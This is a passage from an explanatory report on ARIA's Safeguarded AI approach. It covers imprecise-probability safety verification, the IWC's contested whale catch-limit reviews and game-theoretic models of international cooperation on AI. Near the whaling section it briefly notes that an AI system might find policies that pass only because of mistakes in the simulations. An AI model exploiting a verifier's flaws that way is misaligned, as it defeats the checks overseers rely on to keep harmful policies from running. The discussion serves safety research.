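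Grand-Clément shows that a planner can still work backwards under such a limit by keeping k + 1 copies of every state, one for each number of departures so far. The system can then act more boldly once all k departures have happened, but only if it sees each one when it happens. In the ten-stage plan it can't, because a stage that passes without harm looks the same whether its danger was 1% or zero.

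### Naming the unknowns

Modellers can record which uncertainties are the same one, instead of limiting how many things can go wrong. *Early announcement* (Liell-Cock and Staton, 2024) does this by naming each unknown. An unknown whose name appears in two parts of a model must have the same value in both.

One example starts with a fair coin toss. If the coin lands heads, an unknown determines whether the result is red or green. If it lands tails, an unknown determines whether the result is red or blue. If the same unknown applies in both cases, the result is either always red or equally likely to be green or blue. If there are two separate unknowns, the result could also be, for example, green on heads and red on tails.

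Liell-Cock and Staton (2026), in *Imprecise Probabilistic Programming, Precisely (Functional Pearl)*, show how much this can matter with an example that scores green as 10, blue as −10 and red as 0. With one unknown, the average score is exactly 0 in every case. If a calculation doesn't preserve the shared name, it gives a range of averages from −5 to 5. A specification that forbids an average loss would then reject the program, even though its true average is never negative.

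Names also determine the worst case for the ten-stage plan. If all ten stages share a single unknown, "which stage is dangerous", the worst case is 1%. If each stage has its own unknown, it is 9.6%. Modellers still have to decide which description is true, but anyone who reviews the model can see from the names which one they chose.

In the standard way of combining sets of distributions, the order in which a modeller adds two unrelated unknowns can change the result. Participants at an ARIA workshop in December 2023 asked whether naming the unknowns could fix this. Liell-Cock and Staton proved that it can, and that the resulting bounds are at least as tight as the standard method's. ARIA's programme supported their later work on a programming language that uses the idea.

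The main example is a robot that starts at the first of three points and tries to reach the third in two moves. Each move has its own unknown probability of success, between 0.6 and 0.9.

| First move succeeds | Second move succeeds | Ends at first point | Ends at second | Ends at third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 16% | 48% | 36% |
| 60% | 90% | 4% | 42% | 54% |
| 90% | 60% | 4% | 42% | 54% |
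| 90% | 90% | 1% | 18% | 81% |

The robot therefore reaches its goal with a probability between 36% and 81%. If it can also move backwards, each move has two unknowns and the number of cases rises from 4 to 16. With k unknowns that each have two extreme values, there are 2ᵏ cases, so a model with 40 unknowns has more than a trillion. Finding exact bounds is NP-hard in general, but many practical models have few enough unknowns for a computer to check every case.

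Liell-Cock and Staton offer two faster methods. One carries a range of probabilities through the whole calculation in a single pass. The range always includes the true worst case, but it can be too wide, as in the coloured example. A verifier that used this method would never approve a dangerous policy, though it might reject a safe one. The verifier could try this method first and do the exact calculation only if a policy failed.

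The other method searches for the worst case by changing the unknowns in small steps. It can stop before finding the worst case and so underestimate the danger. In a test on urns with up to fifteen colours, it was accurate only up to nine. A verifier could use it to find reasons to reject a policy, but not to approve one.

Some unknowns don't widen the result. In the Monty Hall problem, a car is behind one of three doors and goats are behind the other two. After the contestant picks a door, the host opens another that has a goat behind it. If the contestant's door hides the car, the host can open either of the other two, and nobody knows which one the host prefers. A contestant who switches doors wins two thirds of the time whatever the host's preference. Parties can leave such details open without losing any useful policies, although each open detail still adds to the computation.

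### When an observation makes things worse

Learning the result of an observation can widen a range of probabilities, whatever the result is. Teddy Seidenfeld and Larry Wasserman analysed this effect, called dilation, in 1993. It is why the agent in Elga's example would pay not to learn whether its coin matched the weather.

Suppose someone tosses a fair coin and, independently, a coin of unknown bias. The fair coin has a 50% chance of heads. Let q be the unknown coin's probability of heads, which could be anything from 0 to 1. The coins match half the time, whatever q is. If you learn that they match, the probability that the fair coin landed heads becomes

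(½ × q) / ½ = q.

If you learn that they don't match, it becomes 1 − q. Either way, a definite 50% turns into a range from 0 to 100%.

Dilation can make an AI system stop something that everyone considers safe in a safety test. For example, all parties might give a pump a 0.5% probability of failing tomorrow, below the 1% ceiling. Someone then adds an alarm that may be wired backwards, so its probability of giving the right signal could be anything from 0 to 100%. If the alarm sounds, the pump's probability of failing could also be anything from 0 to 100%. The same is true if it stays silent, because a backwards alarm is silent when the pump is about to fail. A verifier that updates each hypothesis separately and applies the ceiling again would stop the pump every day.

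As with the earlier examples of replanning, the parties can avoid this by approving a complete plan in advance. A plan to run the pump whatever the alarm does has a 0.5% probability of harm under every hypothesis, but it ignores the alarm even if the alarm works. Testing the alarm is better. If tests show that it gives the right signal between 90% and 99% of the time, whether or not the pump is about to fail, the probability of failure after silence is at most 0.06%, and the pump can run. After an alarm, the probability is between about 4% and 33%, and the pump should stop. The alarm would sound on 1.5% to 10.4% of days.

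### Ways to reduce the losses

Choosing by regret helps when the parties have several safe policies. Suppose one brings 5 units of benefit under either party's hypothesis, and another brings 20 under A and 4 under B. Maximin picks the first because its worst case is one unit better. Minimax regret picks the second because it could fall only 1 unit short of the best choice, while the first could fall 15 short. Neither rule can choose a policy that the ceiling has ruled out. Minimax regret isn't always bolder than maximin. In the slot-machine experiment, it would have favoured the same safe arm as the infra-Bayesian agent, because avoiding the dangerous arm gave up little compared with the possible loss.

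Shorter horizons make the test easier to pass, and ARIA's programme aims to train policies whose guarantees cover a limited period. But the parties can fool themselves by splitting a long plan into short ones. With a rectangular set, the plan whose ten stages may each have a 0.3% danger fails a 1% ceiling. If the parties approve its stages in groups of three, three, three and one, every group passes, but the worst case for the whole plan is still about 3%. Splitting the plan is useful only if the parties learn something between groups that could lead them to stop, or if the groups share a single 1% limit.

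Narrower tasks leave fewer unknowns. A model with ten two-valued unknowns has 1,024 cases, which a computer can easily check. ARIA looks for applications, such as power grids and delivery networks, where scientists broadly agree on how the system works and can measure it well, but "there's just a lot of moving parts". Choosing such tasks should reduce how much usefulness the worst-case test sacrifices, but partly by avoiding the disagreements that a merged model was meant to handle. The tasks also have to be valuable enough for people to accept the limits, and ARIA hopes that such systems can deliver more than 5% of unconstrained AI's potential value.

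A backup policy helps when the main policy is safe in most situations but not all. Suppose the main policy brings 10 units a day and passes verification on 70% of days, and a certified backup brings 4 units every day. A verifier that must approve one policy for all situations in advance would allow only the backup. If it can check each day's conditions as they arise, the system can use the main policy when it passes and the backup otherwise, averaging 8.2 units a day.

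ARIA suggests this kind of checking during operation for systems with too many possible situations to verify in advance. It works for conditions that operators can observe, such as today's demand for electricity, but not for questions that stay unresolved during operation, such as which party is right about a chemical's toxicity. The system must also be able to switch safely, which may be impossible halfway through a manoeuvre.

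Gathering data can do more than any of these if the data concern the hypothesis that determines the worst case. In the first example with parties A and B, the fast policy failed the test because B put its harm at 1.5%. Research that persuaded B to lower its estimate to 1% would let the parties use the fast policy and gain 10 units instead of 6, while research that lowered A's estimate from 0.2% to 0.1% would not change whether the policy passes.

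A plan can need data about many stages before it passes the test. If the ten-party plan has a rectangular set, ruling out the danger at one stage lowers the worst case only from 9.6% to 8.6%. The parties would have to rule it out at nine of the ten stages before the plan passed, so they might give up before they saw any benefit.

Testing the whole plan can take far fewer runs than testing each stage separately. Grand-Clément points out that if a method of building sets from data includes the true probabilities 95% of the time, the worst-case guarantee also holds at least 95% of the time. Suppose the parties want that confidence and a 1% ceiling on harm. If they limit each of the ten stages to 0.1%, they need 99.5% confidence in each stage to have 95% confidence in all ten together. That takes about 5,300 harmless runs of every stage. If they limit the plan as a whole to 1%, about 300 harmless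 runs of the whole plan are enough, provided the runs are independent and conditions don't change. Either way, they need to contain the trials in case some cause harm.

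## What happened when rival parties built joint models

The International Whaling Commission (IWC), whose members include whaling countries and committed opponents of whaling, has tested catch rules against rival hypotheses about whale populations since the 1990s. Its reviews show what can happen when opponents put their hypotheses into one set of tests, although catch rules are simple policies. ARIA hoped that safety guarantees could one day make it rational for rival powers to cooperate on AI, but by 2026 it thought timely international agreement had become less likely.

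### How the IWC tests a catch rule

The IWC's Revised Management Procedure uses a formula called the catch limit algorithm to turn records of past catches and estimates of whale numbers into a limit on future catches. A resolution of the IWC (1994) forbids anyone to adjust the specification unless the Commission expressly instructs them to. Members can therefore still disagree about the whales, but they can't renegotiate the formula at every review.

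Most of the disagreement concerns stocks, which are populations that breed separately. Suppose a region has 20,000 whales. If they all form one stock, a catch of 200 looks harmless because it is 1% of the total. But if 1,000 of them form a separate coastal stock and whalers catch all 200 near the coast, they could take a fifth of that stock in a year. The IWC's Scientific Committee therefore compares several variants of the procedure that divide the ocean into different management areas or spread the catch among them differently.

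The IWC's *Report of the First Intersessional Workshop on the Implementation Review* (2020) describes a process in which scientists first remove hypotheses that are inconsistent with the data. They also try to avoid detailed work on hypotheses that would lead to much the same advice. In *A brief background of the RMP Implementations*, Pastene and Hatanaka explain that the committee then grades each remaining hypothesis as high, medium or low in plausibility. These grades largely determine how much weight the committee gives to the simulations based on each hypothesis.

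A trial combines one hypothesis about stocks with assumptions about other unknowns, such as how fast the whales reproduce, and simulates a hundred years of whaling. The IWC's *Report of the Sub-Committee on Implementation Reviews and Simulation Trials* (2020) sets out how a variant passes. For every stock in the trial, the committee also simulates an equivalent stock on its own, using a cautious setting of the algorithm and a less cautious one. It then compares two measures:

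- the stock's final size, as a share of the number the environment can support
- the lowest ratio, at any time in the century, between the stock's size and the size it would have if people killed whales only by accident

For each measure, the committee uses the value that about 95% of the simulations exceed. A variant is "acceptable" if either measure is above its cautious benchmark, "borderline" if neither is but at least one is above its less cautious benchmark, and "unacceptable" otherwise. For example, if the benchmarks for final size are 55% and 45%, a variant that scores 50% is borderline unless its other measure is above the cautious benchmark.

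These pass marks avoid a problem with absolute ceilings, under which a policy can fail because of harm it didn't cause. If the environment can support only half as many whales by the end of the century, the same decline applies to the equivalent stock, so the benchmark falls too. The second measure also compares whaling with almost no whaling, much as ARIA's example specification compares an AI system's actions with doing nothing.

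A review of Bryde's whales in the western North Pacific shows how much the committee's judgement can matter. One hypothesis was that two stocks live on either side of a boundary, and the other was that they overlap in a zone between them. The committee was satisfied with how all five variants performed if the whales reproduced quickly, so it focused on ten medium-plausibility trials in which they reproduced slowly. The table gives the results for one of the two survey plans the committee considered.

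| Variant | Trials acceptable | Trials borderline | Median catch per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 136 |
| 2 | 4 | 6 | 151 |
| 3 | 8 | 2 | 151 |
| 4 | 5 | 5 | 148 |
| 5 | 4 | 6 | 165 |

A strict worst-case test, requiring an acceptable result in every trial, would have left only variant 1. The sub-committee found that every borderline result was very close to acceptable, so it approved all five variants. Variant 5 allows catching 29 more whales a year than variant 1, and the parties accepted a small departure from the worst-case test to avoid losing that catch.

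### Ten years of argument about minke whales

The committee had much more trouble with common minke whales in the western North Pacific. Its first review lasted from 1993 to 2003. Pastene and Hatanaka's account of that review comes from one side of the dispute, because they worked at Japan's Institute of Cetacean Research, which held the most important genetic data.

Scientists agreed that there was one stock west of Japan, called J, and another to the east, called O, but they disagreed about whether the Pacific had others. Japan ran a research programme from 1994 to 1999 to find out. At a workshop in 1996, participants agreed that the new data were compatible with a single stock in most of the disputed area, but some doubted that the data could reveal small genetic differences. In 2000, another workshop discussed 32 papers, and the only sign of a third stock, called W, came from one genetic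 analysis.

The committee still ended up with four hypotheses. Hypothesis B had only the J and O stocks, and hypothesis A added occasional visits by W far offshore. Both hypotheses came mainly from analyses by Japanese scientists. American scientists proposed hypothesis C, which split O in two and put sharp boundaries between the three Pacific stocks. American and Australian scientists proposed hypothesis D, in which O and W mixed gradually.

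Japanese scientists tried to grade the four hypotheses with the Akaike information criterion, a statistical score that rewards a hypothesis for fitting the data and penalises it for complexity. Hypotheses C and D scored poorly, but the committee couldn't agree that the method was valid for this purpose. According to Pastene and Hatanaka, the committee refused to discuss further Japanese papers on plausibility in 2003, and gave all four a "high" grade so that it could finish the review.

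All six variants were acceptable under hypotheses A and B, but only variants 1 and 5 were acceptable under every hypothesis. C and D ruled out the other four, which illustrates the intersection property of a merged model. Most members recommended variant 5, which gave a larger catch than variant 1. Others recommended variant 6, which gave the best catch under A and B.

The total catch may have mattered less than where whalers could take it. In one trial under hypothesis A, variant 6 gave a median catch of 153 whales a year, including accidental catches, and 132 of the 153 came from the O stock. In a similar trial under hypothesis C, variant 5 gave 151, but 94 of them came from the W stock. Pastene and Hatanaka say small coastal whaling boats couldn't have reached most of the catch that variant 5 allowed.

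They call the whole review useless for managing the whales. That seems too harsh, because the merged tests identified two variants that were acceptable under all four hypotheses, and most members supported one of them. Some members, however, were unwilling to make sacrifices to guard against hypotheses they thought were false.

### What happens when nobody agrees on a grade

The committee adopted new guidelines in 2004. In its next review of the minke whales, finished in 2013, members again couldn't agree on how plausible the three hypotheses were, so this time the committee followed the guidelines and treated them all as "medium". Six of eleven variants were acceptable, four were candidates for approval alongside further research, and one was unacceptable. Some members pointed out that all but two of the unacceptable trial results came from a single hypothesis, which assumed five stocks.

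A default grade gives a party a reason to prevent agreement when it expects to lose the argument about a grade. If the default is "high", supporters of a weak hypothesis can protect it by refusing a lower grade. If the default is "medium", opponents of a strong hypothesis can weaken it by refusing a higher one. This matters because a bad result in a high-weight trial is harder for a variant to survive. The records don't show that anyone used these tactics.

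The records also don't show whether members believed their hypotheses. Scientists from the United States and Australia, whose governments opposed commercial whaling, proposed the hypotheses that restricted coastal catches, and Japanese scientists favoured the ones that allowed more. Each side may have been sincere, but a grading process that depends on agreement can't distinguish sincere objections from strategic ones, and in 2003 the committee had no other accepted method of grading.

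Evidence eventually removed some hypotheses. By 2011, scientists had abandoned C and D, and an updated analysis using the method behind C no longer supported it. But American scientists had proposed the new five-stock hypothesis, and Pastene and Hatanaka expected this hypothesis to send most of the catch offshore again. In 2018, the committee agreed that data on closely related whales had ruled out the version in which the stocks east of Japan never overlap. Genetic results also led scientists to drop two of the hypotheses about North Atlantic minke whales, according to the IWC.

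It took so long partly because a mixture of two stocks can look like a third. Suppose one version of a gene makes up 20% of the copies in one stock and 60% in another. In a sample with equal numbers of whales from both, it makes up 40%, as it could in a separate third stock. Scientists can tell a mixture from a single stock by counting the whales that carry exactly one copy of that version. In a single stock that breeds at random, 2 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 48% of the whales would carry one copy. In the mixture, the share is the average of 32% and 48%, or 40%. The real differences between the disputed stocks are much harder to detect.

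Different methods also gave different answers. At the 2019 workshop, one program that used the whales' locations found up to four groups, while another found only two. The IWC notes that the second program may have little power to separate similar populations that share an area, so its result is weak evidence that no other stocks exist. One group of scientists suspected sequencing errors and excluded genetic types that occurred in only one whale. Others replied that the laboratory's checks made such errors unlikely. A party that can't examine the samples has to decide whether to trust the laboratory.

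### From a tested rule to a quota

The committee's approval of a variant did not allow anyone to catch whales. The IWC has had a moratorium on commercial whaling since the 1980s. Eleven years after the resolution on the procedure's specification, a working group was still trying to complete a wider package of rules called the Revised Management Scheme (IWC, *Report of the Revised Management Scheme Working Group*, 2005). An undated IWC notice states that the process "has not been used for commercial whaling", although the reviews help set quotas for Indigenous communities that hunt for food and cultural reasons.

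Norway and Japan have used the IWC's methods on their own, without giving opponents of whaling a veto over their quotas. *Simulation trials for a re-tuned Catch Limit Algorithm* (Aldrin, Huseby and Schweder, 2006) reports that Norway uses the algorithm to manage its minke whaling. Japan left the IWC in 2019 and resumed commercial whaling the next day. Its Fisheries Agency bases quotas on calculations by Japanese specialists, with a review by independent international scientists, according to *Revision of the catch limit for western North Pacific common minke whales* by Japan's RMP Team.

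This supports the earlier point that a party's right to block a policy is only as strong as the other parties' need for cooperation. Opponents of whaling could delay a joint decision for as long as they liked, but they couldn't stop a country that was willing to act alone. Agreeing on a formula also didn't settle the dispute, because some members objected to commercial whaling itself.

A merged model for AI would raise harder problems. The whale hypotheses differ mainly in the number of stocks and where they live, so scientists can simulate them all with the same population model. Rival accounts of an advanced AI system's effects might not even use the same terms. The catch limit algorithm is also a fixed formula, so it can't search for mistakes in the simulations. An AI system might find policies that pass only because of such mistakes.

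Whale managers can also usually correct errors, because they repeat the reviews about every six years and can lower the catch limit if new surveys show that a stock has declined. They might still lose a small stock, but some of the harms people fear from AI would leave nobody able to hold another review. A country that leaves and hunts whales alone mainly endangers the whales where it hunts, while one that leaves and builds a dangerous AI system alone could endanger everyone.

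### ARIA's case for cooperation

In its first Safeguarded AI thesis, ARIA tried to show when rival powers would have a reason to accept safety guarantees. It hoped for a scientific consensus that AI systems with such guarantees could protect humanity from dangerous AI in less than 15 years. It also wanted those systems to provide more than 5% of unconstrained AI's potential value in the meantime. Together, these conditions were supposed to make cooperation a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither side could do better by changing its strategy alone.

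An appendix gives the model behind this claim. Two players each choose between the safe approach and racing ahead with mainstream AI. An accident is worth 0 to both, and winning a race without an accident is worth 1. The safe approach reduces the probability of an accident but delays most of AI's benefits for T years. During that period it provides only a fraction α₀ of the benefits each year. If the annual benefits are otherwise constant, the fraction of the total value that remains is

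α = γᵀ + α₀(1 − γᵀ),

where γ is the discount factor. ARIA sets γ at 1/1.0533, based on the American central bank's interest rate. A delay of ten years with α₀ at 16.9% gives an α of about 66%, which is the figure ARIA reports.

Let m be the probability of an accident if a player races and s the probability under the safe approach. If both choose safety, each gets about α(1 − s). A player that races while the other chooses safety almost certainly wins, and gets about 1 − m. Cooperation is therefore an equilibrium if

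α(1 − s) ≥ 1 − m.

ARIA argues that 50% is the least confident estimate of an accident's probability. Suppose m is 50%, s is 5%, and a player that loses a race without an accident keeps 20% of the winner's value. Racing is then worth 0.50 against a safe player and 0.30 against another racer, while choosing safety against a racer is worth 0.10. The next table applies these assumptions to the three points on ARIA's chart.

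| Point on the chart | Years needed | Value in the meantime | α | Worth to each if both choose safety | Type of game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception in 2024 | 30 | 3% | 23% | 0.22 | Deadlock |
| Perception after a successful programme | 13 | 6% | 54% | 0.51 | Stag hunt |
| Reality after a successful programme | 10 | 16.9% | 66% | 0.63 | Stag hunt |

In a deadlock, both players would rather race than have both choose safety. In a stag hunt, both do best if both choose safety, but each should race if it expects the other to. On the assumptions above, a player at the most favourable point should choose safety only if it thinks the other is at least 61% likely to do the same. At the middle point, the threshold is about 95%. So a successful programme would make cooperation possible, but not likely between parties that distrust each other.

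The 5% threshold also matters less than the delay. With a 15-year delay, α is 46% if the safe approach provides nothing during that time and 49% if it provides 5%. Shortening the delay to ten years raises α to 62%. At 15 years and 5%, cooperation just fails to be an equilibrium when m is 50%, even if the safe approach never causes an accident. But if players discounted the future at 1% a year, α would be 87%. The case for cooperation therefore depends on how patient governments are as well as on what engineers can build.

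The model also leaves out disagreement about the danger. At the most favourable point, with s still at 5%, cooperation is an equilibrium only if both players put m at 37% or more. A government that puts m at 10% would expect a payoff of 0.90 from racing and 0.63 from cooperating. ARIA's sensitivity analysis shows that the type of game changes as m rises, but it uses the same m for both players. A merged model could let governments that disagree about m agree on which policies are safe, but it couldn't by itself make the less worried government want to use the shared test.

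ARIA also assumes that if both rivals choose safety, the loser of the race would keep at least 99% of the winner's value, because a safe system would serve many countries. If the loser kept only 20%, the average value of cooperation at the most favourable point would fall from 0.63 to 0.38, and racing would again be the better choice. Rivals that expected the winner to keep most of the benefits would therefore have little reason to cooperate, however good the safety guarantees were.

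ARIA's plans for cooperation were more modest than its model. They included joint workshops, research visits and working groups, particularly with countries whose researchers don't need British security clearance to study sensitive technology. Work with these partners could develop the tools, but it wouldn't test whether hostile governments would accept them. ARIA also wanted the modelling software to be open source, so that different actors could eventually check whether one another's AI systems followed international rules.

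### The change of course in 2026

By May 2026, ARIA had concluded that timely international consensus on this approach was less likely, and it turned to making society more resilient. This fits Dalrymple's later view that the necessary coordination was no longer politically feasible. But ARIA says it moved £18 million from training machine-learning systems to building software tools because frontier AI had advanced faster than it expected. It cancelled the planned machine-learning part of the programme and will begin its applications with cybersecurity.

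ARIA still wants a modelling framework that can handle both Bayesian and Knightian uncertainty, and it lists the move from probabilistic to imprecise models as one way to extend what people can verify. ARIA gave up on timely agreement among the major powers before hostile parties had tried to build a model with its tools, so the change of course isn't evidence that the mathematics failed.

The new applications will test only part of the idea. People who check software can often agree on what the program does and what counts as an error, even if they disagree about much else. Rival hypotheses are more likely to matter in the scientific modelling of epidemics, ecosystems and economies, another area ARIA mentions, where causes are uncertain and evidence comes in many forms. ARIA suggests that verification in this area may have to aim for consistency rather than correctness. A consistency check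 could show that two claims contradict each other, but not which one is true.

ARIA's planned database would preserve separate branches of a model and identify the constraint that two conflicting edits violate, which would help parties see exactly where they disagree. They would still have to decide whether to settle the conflict or keep both versions as rival hypotheses. The whaling dispute shows that this decision can take years even when everyone uses the same simulations.

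ARIA now treats getting other parties to accept a proof as a separate research problem, because a proof has little value if nobody else will rely on it. A regulator or rival also needs to know that the proof applies to the AI system the owner actually intends to run, and the owner may not want to reveal how that system works. ARIA suggests that zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a claim without revealing the information behind it, could help, but says they need further work before they can be used this way.
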